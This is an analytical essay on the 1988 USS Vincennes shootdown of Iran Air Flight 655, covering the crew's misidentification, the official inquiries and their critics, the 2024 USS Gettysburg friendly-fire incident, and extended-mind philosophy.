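Unlike the ships Hutchins studied, the Vincennes had computers that recorded what its radar detected and which buttons most of the operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, compared these recordings with the crew's testimony minute by minute in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). But the computers did not save what the captain and the two officers beside him did at their consoles. The crew's main internal voice circuit was not recorded either, according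 to Dotterway's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992). What people said on that circuit is known only from their memories.

### The equipment and the people using it

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missile controls. Aegis could track many aircraft at once, but it could not identify their type, and its radar did not show operators how big they were. Operators had to judge an aircraft's type from its behaviour, its answers to radio calls and its coded replies to radio queries from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. Only military aircraft use the IFF setting called Mode II. Both civil and military aircraft use Mode III, so a Mode III reply does not prove that an aircraft is civilian.

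Captain Will Rogers sat facing the large screens in the combat information center (CIC). The officer on his right ran the fight against surface vessels, and the officer on his left advised him on aircraft. The operators who tracked aircraft sat together in a part of the room called "air alley". They included the identification supervisor, who read the IFF replies, and the tactical information coordinator, who passed information about aircraft to the senior officers.

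A third officer in air alley, the anti-air warfare coordinator, would normally have directed this work, but for operations in the Gulf Rogers had given most of that job to the adviser on his left. This put an experienced officer next to the captain but left a much less experienced one as coordinator, working mainly as a console operator. The adviser also had to report by radio to the regional commander on both the air and the surface situation, and Fogarty thought this reduced the adviser's ability to assess the aircraft himself.

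The tapes show that the anti-air warfare coordinator had trouble firing a missile. Firing required a sequence of button presses, and he repeatedly pressed "engage" when the computer was prompting him to select a weapon. Another operator, who needed him to finish, pressed a request button more than twenty times. The coordinator's mistakes did not cause anyone to misidentify the airliner, but they are good evidence, independent of anyone's opinion of him, that the post was weak.

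### Seven minutes

The Vincennes was already in a gun battle. Iranian gunboats had fired on its helicopter that morning, and at 10:13 local time the Vincennes and the USS Montgomery opened fire on a group of them. The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, where military and civil aircraft shared the airport, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. A year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors.

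The airliner took off at 10:17, and the Vincennes's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. Under a standing order, the crew labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". They began sending radio warnings at 10:19. At 10:20 the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14. The ship's forward gun jammed in the same minute. To aim the other gun, the Vincennes turned so sharply that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre.

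At 10:21 Captain Rogers's air adviser told the regional commander that the ship would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away unless it turned back. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Another officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The aircraft reached 20 miles at 10:22, but Rogers held his fire. At 10:24:05 he turned the firing key. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, 8 miles away.

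The table compares the tapes with what some of the crew reported at the time or recalled afterwards. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Data on the tapes | Crew members' reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, Mode III code 6760 | Mode III code 6675 |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III code 6760 | Mode II code 1100, an F-14 |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, 360 knots, climbing | Descending |
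| 10:23 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 or 7,800 feet, 450 knots |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots, climbing | 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending |

There is no serious doubt that the airliner climbed until the missiles hit it. The ship's radar measured its altitude, the aircraft's IFF equipment transmitted it separately, and both sets of figures rose steadily.

### How the airliner became an F-14

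The crew had learned that Iranian F-14s used Mode II code 1100, but the airliner did not send that code. The tapes contain only civil code 6760, and the manufacturer told American officials that it had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II equipment.

Fogarty attributed the code to a different aircraft. The identification supervisor had a separate IFF display with a range gate, a setting that limits the display to replies from a chosen distance. When he selected the airliner as it took off, the gate was over the airport at Bandar Abbas. He kept the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds while its symbol moved towards the ship on his screen, but the gate stayed over the airport because an operator had to move it by hand. If a military aircraft on the ground there answered the ship's query, its code would have appeared on his display as though the airliner had sent it. The signal might not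 normally have reached a ship that far away, but layers of air over the sea were carrying radio waves unusually long distances that day.

This is plausible, but nobody identified the aircraft that sent the code. The timing also doesn't quite fit, because the supervisor remembered seeing code 1100 three or four minutes before the engagement, probably after those 90 seconds had ended. Several other people remembered hearing about an F-14 even earlier, from the ship's signals intelligence room, but the operator there denied reporting one.

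The identification supervisor checked the list of commercial flights at his console when the aircraft first appeared, but did not find a match. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the darkness in the CIC, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. The flight was scheduled to leave at 9:50 and left at 10:17, which matches the 27-minute delay that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave in his endorsement of the report. A figure of 18 minutes, attributed to the organisational researcher Gene Rochlin, does not fit those times.

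The crew could not easily have found out about the delay. They kept the ship's only radio suitable for civil aviation frequencies on the international distress channel, and retuning it could take an hour. Meanwhile, the pilot was talking to air traffic controllers on other frequencies. At about 10:24 he made a routine report that he was climbing through 12,000 feet.

After the supervisor's announcement, an operator put an F-14 label beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screens. The Vincennes's recorded warnings on the military distress channel also changed, from "unidentified Iranian aircraft" to "Iranian fighter" and finally to "Iranian F-14". Navy briefers had already told ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on that channel. On the civil channel, the ship kept calling an unknown or unidentified aircraft. Fogarty thought the pilots probably weren't listening to the civil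 channel because they were busy with the climb and with two sets of controllers.

The F-14 label is a representational state in Hutchins's sense, and it was much easier to pass around than the evidence behind it. Anyone who looked at the screen could see the label, but not that it depended on a code that had appeared briefly on a separate display. The main computer still held only the civil code.

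### The reassigned track number

Rogers later offered an explanation for the reports that the aircraft was descending. American and allied ships shared radar tracks over a data link, and each track had a four-digit number. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. The frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The Aegis computer matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474 without alerting the operators.

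In Rogers's account, which Dotterway obtained in interviews, another American ship then happened to give the number 4474 to an A-6, a US Navy attack aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. The A-6 was descending and gaining speed. When the airliner was about 20 miles from the Vincennes, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator who typed in that number, instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, would have seen the A-6's figures.

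The tapes support part of this account. A British destroyer reported a friendly strike aircraft over the link as track 4474, and at 10:22 someone at one of the Vincennes's consoles selected that track for five seconds. The aircraft was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Fogarty had ruled out a track-number problem because no two aircraft shared the number 4131 at the time. That doesn't address Rogers's account, in which two aircraft used 4474, one after the other.

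Dotterway tested the idea by plotting altitude against distance. The correlation in the computer data was weak (−0.29) with the 10:22 reading included and nearly perfect (−0.997) without it, as one would expect for a single aircraft climbing steadily towards the ship. This shows that the reading came from a different aircraft, which its distance and bearing had already made clear, but not that anyone told the captain about the reading.

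The speeds are better evidence for Rogers. Two operators recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to the A-6's 448 and much faster than the airliner, which never went above about 385. But the A-6 was at 11,900 feet, not 7,800, and an operator who looked for only five seconds would not see that it was descending unless he noticed the number change. The distance of 110 miles should also have looked wrong. Dotterway had no testimony from the person at that console, and the main source for the captain's question is Rogers, who had an interest in the answer. Nancy Roberts, who supervised the thesis, pursued the question in *The Vicennes incident*, whose subtitle raises the possibility of "another player on the stage". The A-6's influence on the crew is an inference, although the change of track number is well established.

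### The last altitude reports

The large screens showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but they could not show its current altitude, which operators read on a small text display at their own consoles. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, they had to remember an earlier number and compare it with the new one. They had nothing like a cockpit's speed bugs to show them the change at a glance. After the accident, Crowe recommended that designers consider adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens.

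Rogers relied on spoken reports, most of them from the tactical information coordinator. This petty officer feared that the senior officers would forget about the aircraft during the gun battle, so he called out an update whenever there was a gap on the circuit. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The captain's air adviser passed on the reports of falling altitude without checking the display in front of him, and later said of the people reporting to him, "I had no reason to doubt them."

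Crowe accepted that the altitude reports reaching Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, and he placed the first false report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The tactical information coordinator, however, remembered reporting a falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. According to the tapes, the aircraft was 12 miles away at 10:24:00 and 10 miles away when the first missile launched 22 seconds later, so it was about 11.5 miles away when Rogers turned the key. If the coordinator's memory was exact, all three reports came too late to affect the decision. Yet Rogers testified that he had heard the aircraft was descending, and other witnesses placed the first such reports at 20 miles or more. A recording of the internal circuit might have shown when the reports were made.

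Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have confused distance with altitude, or that he called out only distances and his listeners took them for altitudes. The airliner was at about 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away, so distances called out as "eleven", "ten" and "nine" could easily have sounded like the altitudes of an aircraft descending from that height. The coordinator recalled that the airliner was at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

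The figure of 7,800 feet may instead come from the airliner's fall towards the sea, when it passed through that altitude about 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Fogarty concluded that one air controller had remembered this reading as the altitude at the time of the attack. Other witnesses may have made the same mistake or picked up the number from one another.

Four people in the CIC believed the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached this conclusion independently. If all four had heard the same shout on the same circuit, their agreement would be much weaker confirmation than agreement among the separate bearings of a navigation team.

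The effect of the altitude reports on the decision is also uncertain. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this report alone settled the decision, given how much else was uncertain and how little time was left.

### Scenario fulfillment

The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning an unconscious tendency to make new information fit a story one already believes. On this account, the tactical information coordinator was so sure that an F-14 was attacking that he misread or misreported the numbers in front of him. Something similar happens in Hutchins's simulated groups, where an early interpretation suppresses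 later evidence.

The inquiry also found that the tactical information coordinator thought the anti-air warfare coordinator was a weak leader and began to take over his role. This may help explain why one petty officer's reports had so much influence, whatever caused him to make them.

Scenario fulfillment does not easily explain when the errors began. The crew announced an F-14 at 10:20, but many of them went on reading the altitude fairly accurately. The tactical information coordinator himself recalled 11,000 feet at 15 miles, which was correct. The radio warnings are stronger evidence because the ship recorded them. Between 10:19 and 10:22 the crew broadcast altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, all close to the computer's figures. For two minutes after identifying the aircraft as a fighter, they were still telling it that it was climbing. Stress may have become much worse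 as the aircraft got closer, but that is an additional assumption.

Dotterway concluded that stress mattered less than Fogarty's team had thought. She put more weight on the crew's failure to distinguish two aircraft, which she attributed to a lack of negative feedback (checks that detect and correct errors). Her explanation and Fogarty's are compatible. An operator might see the A-6's speed, or mishear a distance as an altitude, and not question the figure because he expected it of an attacking fighter. Scenario fulfillment explains why nobody caught the false reports more convincingly than it explains where the numbers came from.

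### What the crew of the USS Sides concluded

The USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same airliner and sharing data over the same link. Crew members remembered seeing the plane climb to about 11,000 feet, with a Mode III code in the 6700s. Two said they had identified it as a commercial flight. Another remembered growing excitement and yelling in the ship's combat information center about a commercial aircraft. The captain, Commander David Carlson, judged that the airliner was not a threat.

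Even if the crew of the Sides had the same evidence as the crew of the Vincennes and got the right answer, they are a poor control group. The airliner was heading towards the Vincennes and was going to pass the Sides at a distance, and the Sides was not in a gun battle. Carlson's reasons were also mostly about the danger to his own ship, which was easier to judge than whether the aircraft was an airliner. He cited the aircraft's course, the absence of radar signals from it, past experience, and the limited ability of an F-14 to attack ships. The last reason would hold even if he thought the aircraft was an F-14.

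The testimony has its own weaknesses. The crew of the Sides gave it after learning what the Vincennes had hit, and investigators had no data tapes from the Sides to check it against. The officer directing the Sides's weapons did not remember anyone telling him that the aircraft was a commercial flight. He had earlier ordered his crew to lock a fire-control radar onto it.

At least some people on the Sides read the airliner's altitude correctly and recognised a civil flight, which is still evidence against the idea that its behaviour would have misled anyone. By then the Sides was under Rogers's tactical command, but according to Rogers, nobody on board passed on Carlson's judgement. Carlson had turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft farther west.

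## How blame for the Vincennes was assigned

Fogarty submitted his report on 28 July 1988, less than four weeks after the shootdown. He found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy and recommended that nobody face discipline. In his view, Captain Rogers had acted prudently, given what his crew told him, the few minutes he had, and his belief that the aircraft threatened two American ships.

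General Crist agreed about the captain but not about the air adviser on his left, who had reported that the aircraft was descending when the display in front of him showed it climbing. On 5 August Crist issued the adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate. He was Lieutenant Commander Lustig, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Admiral Crowe opposed the letter. He thought that Lustig's performance was not culpable, and that such a letter should be a private lesson, which the publicity had made impossible. On 19 August Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the withdrawal of the letter, the only formal penalty for any individual in the published documents.

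Carlucci and Crowe did not deny that the crew had made mistakes. Carlucci says in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that the question was whether the mistakes were critical and whether they came from negligence. Crowe argued that they were not critical. He wrote that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

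Crowe's argument shifts blame from the crew to the Navy's procedures. If the Vincennes would probably have shot down the airliner even without the false identification, then the rules for identifying aircraft were dangerous, and correcting the crew's mistakes would not have made the next airliner much safer. But Fogarty's findings cast doubt on this argument, because he thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers, which showed a climbing aircraft with a civil code. Carlucci approved both men's conclusions without resolving their disagreement.

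He also approved the finding that Aegis had "performed as designed". This was true of the sensors, whose data were accurate, but equipment can work as designed and still mislead its operators, as the lamp at Three Mile Island did. Fogarty and Crowe both cleared Aegis of blame, yet they also criticized its design. Fogarty asked the Navy to look for a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected aircraft, and to reconsider the large screens that could not show altitude. Crowe, who had visited a mock-up of the Aegis displays, thought the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

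Some people in Washington suspected that officials had leaked the finding of human error to protect Aegis, which the Navy's carrier groups depended on. Time magazine reported the suspicion but gave no evidence for it, and the tapes support the finding that the radar data were right.

### Iran's responsibility and the settlement

Fogarty wrote that Iran had to share responsibility because it let an airliner fly close to a battle. Crowe gave Iran "the principal responsibility". He argued that Iranian forces had started the fighting, that the United States had repeatedly warned airlines about the danger in the Gulf, and that the airliner's crew had negligently failed to monitor the distress channel or answer the ship.

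The general warnings are the strongest part of this case, because Iran had known since at least September 1987 that American ships might fire on aircraft that did not identify themselves. The rest is weaker. The American ships opened fire on the gunboats only four minutes before the airliner took off, and Crowe himself thought that nobody had told its pilots about the battle. Fogarty found that the Navy's radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Crowe also accepted a heavy workload as an excuse for Rogers but not for the pilots, who were busy with the climb.

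Iran accused the United States of shooting down the airliner deliberately. Fogarty rejected this, and the recordings support him, since the crew addressed warnings to an "Iranian F-14" before firing. About 25 minutes after the launch, the crew also reported to their superiors that they had shot down an F-14.

The Reagan administration offered to compensate the victims' families but continued to describe the decision to fire as justified self-defence. In May 1989 Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, accusing it of breaking treaties protecting civil aviation. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled. The United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians who died, without accepting legal liability. The settlement left open whether the shootdown was lawful and whether anyone deserved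 blame for it.

### A unit that nobody judged

Crowe defended the captain by describing the crew as a single system. He wrote that watch teams "train as a unit and function as a unit ...". A captain has to rely on his subordinates because nobody can double-check every piece of data during combat. Hutchins might have written something similar about a navigation team, and Crowe's description accurately fits a combat information center (CIC), where Rogers could not have read every console himself.

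Crowe used the point that the team does the work only to judge the captain, and did not ask whether the team had done it well. He held that Rogers had reasonably trusted Lustig and that Lustig had no reason to doubt the petty officers. According to Fogarty, the petty officer who gave the false altitudes had unconsciously distorted the data under stress. Neither account explained how a group of people who had all behaved excusably, using computers that worked, mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter.

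Fogarty examined the crew's training and organisation. He judged the training adequate and the battle plan sound, and found that experienced and qualified people filled every post in the air-defence team except the coordinator's. He recommended strengthening that post and relieving the air adviser of his radio duties. Crowe added that the coordinator or the air adviser should confirm important reports, such as a sudden descent, before the captain fires. Lustig had not made this check. Crowe could recommend it without blaming Lustig for omitting it and still be consistent, but he did not ask why the ship had no procedure requiring it.

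The regional commander approved the engagement, but he had no usable live data link and could not verify what the Vincennes told him, so his approval did not supply the missing check either. Fogarty nevertheless found that the commander had decided correctly, given the information he had and his confidence in Rogers and Aegis.

### Rochlin's criticism of the inquiry

By Navy tradition, the captain alone answers for everything that happens on his ship, and inquiries often judge his decision by what the hearing officers would have done with the same information. Gene Rochlin, a Berkeley researcher who had studied operations aboard American aircraft carriers, argued in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (1990) that the investigators should instead have asked how the situation had become so bad and why the information reaching the captain was so far from reality. He granted that Fogarty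 had touched on both matters, but not in enough depth to explain them.

Rochlin argued that the Navy went straight from clearing the individuals to blaming the Iran-Iraq war, as did most of the press and Congress. He thought the explanation lay between these two levels, in the ship's people, machines and procedures. He compared the Navy's satisfaction with Aegis to saying that the operation succeeded but the patient died.

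He also rejected stress as an excuse. Warship designers have to assume that the crew will be frightened and confused in battle. If a ship cannot operate correctly in those conditions, it has failed as a weapon, however good its radar is. Rochlin notes that Rogers and Lustig later received medals whose citations did not mention the airliner.

Rochlin himself attributed the failure to the way Aegis had changed the crew's role. On the carriers he studied, the officer running a battle gathered information from many sources and built his own picture of what was happening. He thought that on the Vincennes this officer had become one more input to the process, while the captain mainly authorised its result. The crew had trained to carry out a prepared response to an attack and had no time to think of other explanations for what they saw. The crew of the USS Sides, with simpler equipment, had been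 free to try different explanations until one fitted.

This theory is less convincing than his criticism of the inquiry. Rochlin had watched carrier crews in training, not an Aegis crew in battle, and the Sides was not fighting gunboats. The theory also fits the tapes poorly, since the false altitudes came from people talking to one another, and the captain might have done better to trust the computer more. But the Navy could have investigated why the information was wrong without accepting Rochlin's answer.

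Rochlin's comparison with the USS Stark is more useful. The crew of the Stark failed to recognise a real attacker in 1987, while the crew of the Vincennes accepted false signs of an attack. After the Stark, the Navy revised its rules to emphasise that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In signal detection terms, this lowered the evidence a captain needed to fire without making it any easier to tell an airliner from a fighter. Rochlin observed that designers of nuclear weapons systems had long worried about both failing to fire and firing by mistake, but that few people had applied the same thinking to conventional weapons.

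Five psychologists, chosen through the American Psychological Association, testified to the House Armed Services Committee on 6 October 1988. In Rochlin's account, much of their testimony concerned decisions under stress and the government's failure to fund enough research on them, which psychologists had an obvious interest in. They also said that it was no longer enough to blame "operator error" for disasters involving complex technology. One called the events on the Vincennes an example of "glass cockpit" syndrome, which Rochlin considered a property of highly sophisticated systems under stress.

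Rochlin complained that neither the committee nor the Navy wanted to pursue this line of inquiry. Researchers later took it up. Hew (2017) writes in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* that the incident "galvanized a generation of research" in cognitive engineering.

### Could the captain know what the symbols meant?

Patrick Hew, an Australian defence scientist, asks whether a command system can leave its commander unfit to receive praise or blame. He begins with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, and people outside pass him cards with Chinese symbols. He uses a rulebook in English to work out which cards to pass back. His answers are always right, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise follow a program perfectly without having a mind.

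Hew replaces the man with a commander and the cards with symbols on a radar display. A commander who mechanically followed a rule such as "fire if this symbol enters that circle" would contribute as little as the man in the room. Hew concludes that such a commander would not be a moral agent, by which he means someone who can be held morally responsible for an action.

Hew derives two conditions from this. A commander must think about what the symbols mean, and must be able to find out whether they are true, for example by checking that a sensor is working and that the crew is using it correctly. A system that prevents either undermines the commander's moral agency. Hew does not claim that meeting both conditions is enough to make someone a moral agent.

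He had expected to find that the Vincennes's CIC made its commander handle symbols mindlessly, but decided this would be extremely hard to establish because it required knowing what was in another person's mind. He came to suspect that the meaning was lost when people and machines passed information to one another. One example is the reused track number 4474, which an operator apparently typed in as four digits although Rogers probably meant the approaching aircraft. The other is the military IFF code that appeared beside the airliner's symbol.

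Both examples concern information before it reached the captain, and the track number's influence on the crew remains unproven. Rogers himself seems to have met Hew's first condition. According to Crist, Rogers rejected his air adviser's request to fire at 20 miles because the ship had not detected the radar signals he would have expected from a fighter, which suggests he was not mechanically following a rule about distance.

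The second condition gives a mixed result. Rogers had no practical way to discover that the F-14 identification depended on a range gate at someone else's console. Altitude was easier to check. Lustig had the figure in front of him and Rogers had a similar display, but his practice was to leave it to operators who, he said, were better trained to read it. Hew holds that a commander who can check a sensor and chooses not to has chosen ignorance and is accountable for that choice. By his argument, Rogers had a good excuse for believing the false code but a much weaker one for believing the false altitude, unless the gun battle left him no time to look.

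It is also misleading to say that acting on false information removes a person's moral agency. Suppose a doctor gives a patient the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle. The doctor may have a complete excuse, but is still the person who gave the drug and can explain why. Rogers was in a similar position and gave the inquiry more than a dozen reasons for his decision. Hew suggests that if a system did remove a commander's responsibility, that responsibility might pass to the people who designed, authorised or built the system, but he knows of no established way to divide it among them.

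### The captain's earlier choices

Rochlin and Hew focus on the minutes after the airliner took off, but Rogers had made important choices before then. Crowe listed the gun battle first among the problems that Rogers "could not control or discount". Yet in Crowe's account, the Vincennes and the Montgomery moved towards the gunboats, two of the gunboats turned towards the ships, and both ships opened fire after receiving permission. So Rogers had at least some control over whether he was in a gun battle when the airliner appeared.

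Other evidence suggests Rogers was too ready to fight. Commander Carlson of the Sides wrote in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that the Vincennes had seemed consistently aggressive in the month before the shootdown. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged on television that the ship had been inside Iranian territorial waters when it fired the missiles, contradicting earlier Navy statements. In Rogers's defence, Iranian boats had been threatening merchant ships, his superiors had sent him to support the Montgomery, and one group of boats had fired on his helicopter.

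Aristotle, in a passage Hew quotes, says that a drunk man deserves punishment for what he does in ignorance, because he had the power not to get drunk. A captain may likewise be to blame for what he failed to notice because a battle took up his attention, if he could have avoided the battle and foreseen the danger to airliners. The captain of the Vincennes could probably have foreseen the danger, since he knew that civil flights used Bandar Abbas. It is harder to settle whether he could have avoided the battle, because the Navy's account does not examine in any depth what would have happened if he had kept his distance.

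Rogers also made the decision to fire. He had turned down his adviser's recommendation at 20 miles, so he was evidently able to refuse. By the time he turned the key he had less time and worse information, which may reduce his blame, but he still had to decide whether to accept the risk of being wrong. Rochlin's criticism of the inquiry is compatible with blaming Rogers for that decision.

### The USS Gettysburg

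Early on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken them for anti-ship missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen were firing at American ships. The two people in the first jet ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second jet missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

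The Navy published its investigation on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists weaknesses on the cruiser and across the carrier strike group, the ships and aircraft operating with the carrier. Reporters who read the investigation describe how these weaknesses combined.

The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment on the Vincennes had apparently displayed another aircraft's code, while the Gettysburg's failed to show that the approaching jets were friendly. The Gettysburg's system had broken down intermittently for weeks, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know it was out of order. The data link used to track friendly aircraft had been unreliable too. A helicopter landing forced the crew to reduce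 their radar coverage, and a surveillance aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

The watch in the CIC changed while the jets were returning. Nobody had told the new operators about the IFF fault, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, according to The Washington Times (2025). Other information should have shown them that the jets were friendly. But people on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, Air Force Times reports. Unlike Hutchins's navigators, who regularly caught one another's errors, the watch team did not correct this belief in time.

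The Gettysburg investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team was "unable to help him regain it". They also found a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people with enough information to see the mistake did not intervene firmly enough to stop it. Crowe had treated the captain's dependence on his team as a reason to excuse him, but the investigators considered helping the captain part of the team's job and concluded that the team had not done it.

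The Gettysburg investigators still blamed the ship's captain. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", though people at several levels could have prevented it. They also applied a stricter standard than Crowe had in 1988. Crowe judged Rogers by "what was in his mind at the time", whereas they judged the Gettysburg's captain by "the totality of information available" to him. Rogers would have been much harder to defend by that standard, because the Vincennes's computers showed a climbing aircraft with a civil code.

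The investigators examined much more than the captain's actions. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two, and the cruiser had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes. Task & Purpose also reports that the investigators found the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot. After the first missile, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, whose job included relaying cease-fire orders, gave none for almost five minutes. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he too had failed by not properly assessing the combined risk from faulty equipment and an underprepared strike group.

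The Navy had separated some of these questions from the start. Breaking Defense (2025) describes three reviews: one of the incident, one of the strike group, and one by the Naval Safety Center to collect lessons. Better methods may not entirely explain the different tone from 1988. Nobody had died, the aircraft was the Navy's own, and no foreign government was demanding compensation.

### Whom each inquiry may let off

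A wider inquiry can find problems that replacing the captain would not fix. The IFF problem affected the Gettysburg and other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis. A board that asked only whether the captain had been reasonable might have missed these problems or treated them merely as an excuse for him.

Because the 1988 inquiry was narrower, people who were not on the ship escaped blame. Crowe noted that the investigation did not focus on the decision to send an Aegis cruiser into the Gulf. He then defended the decision because he considered Aegis the best protection against Iran's shore-based missiles. He may have been right, but he was the country's most senior military officer, and an independent inquiry would have been better placed to judge the decision.

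A wider inquiry can also protect individuals, if it finds fault at so many levels that nobody has to answer for a particular decision. The Gettysburg investigators avoided this in their findings by criticising both the captain's decision and the conditions that led to it. But the Navy blacked out the names and any punishments before publishing the report. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had held people accountable but said he felt no obligation "to publish those results to the world".

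The captain, Justin Hodges, handed over command on 30 January 2025. Several news outlets wrote that the Navy had relieved him, but naval officers also use "relieved" for an ordinary change of command. The Washington Times reports that he had finished a standard two-year tour, and the published report does not reveal whether his departure was a punishment. The jets' aircrew's accounts of the night appeared on social media months before the Navy published its findings. Investigators attributed the disclosures to the aircrew's anger that nobody seemed to be fixing the problem or taking responsibility for it.

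## Does the whole system think or act?

Admiral Crowe wrote that a watch team functions as a unit, but the Navy did not ask whether that unit could itself think or make a decision. Philosophers took up this kind of question in the 1990s, and many used Hutchins's navigation team as an example. They disagree about whether such a team thinks and whether it would be an agent if it did.

### Otto's notebook

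In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside the body. They started with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the same turn takes about 1,000. They found that players often turn a shape on the screen to see whether it will fit.

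Suppose a player had a brain implant that turned shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would probably count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the button differently. Their general rule, known as the parity principle, is that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside.

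Their best-known example extends this from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. If he had mistakenly written "51st Street", he would have believed that instead, although nothing inside his head would have been different.

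One objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address when he reads the page. Clark and Chalmers answered that this adds a pointless step to the explanation, just as it would if we explained Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

Clark and Chalmers did not want the mind to include everything a person could look up, so they listed four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, trusts that information automatically, and consciously accepted it in the past. They were unsure whether the fourth feature was necessary.

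Much of the fix cycle lacks these features. Otto trusts his notebook automatically, but the plotter did not write the bearings in the log and checks them against one another. The printed chart is a better candidate, since the plotter relies on its landmark positions without measuring them again.

But even if the chart were part of a mind, that mind would be the plotter's. Clark and Chalmers allowed that one person's beliefs could partly depend on another person, such as a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals, but those beliefs would still belong to the customer. As Blomberg points out, Clark's account always centres on one organism, whereas the systems that Hutchins's followers study often have nobody in control of the whole process. A ship's captain decides where to go, but doesn't direct each step of fixing the ship's position.

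### Why an extended mind is not a group agent

Clark and Chalmers cited Hutchins's book as research in keeping with their view, and other writers came to use "distributed cognition" as another name for the extended mind. Blomberg argues that Hutchins's theory actually combines four claims:

- **Ethnography:** cognitive science has a poor account of what minds do, and descriptions of people at work can improve it.
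- **Computation:** a group of people with their tools is a computational system, and cognitive science should study it as a unit.
- **Extension:** cognitive processes can include things outside a person's body.
- **Agency:** a system of people and tools can have a form of agency, and can itself remember, perceive and reason.

Someone can accept the first three claims and reject the fourth. A researcher who watches a market trader use an abacus might learn something about arithmetic that laboratory studies had missed, describe the trader and the beads as one computational system, and conclude that the beads are part of the trader's thinking, but the trader would still be the only agent.

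Blomberg also looked for an argument that would lead from the extended mind to the whole navigation team as a cognitive system. Drawing the system's boundary where little information crosses does not work, as the telephone circuit showed. Another possibility is to treat the rest of the team as surroundings on which each extended mind depends. However, if a dense exchange of information makes something part of a mind, then anything connected that densely is already part of that mind, and the argument cannot bring in the rest of the team.

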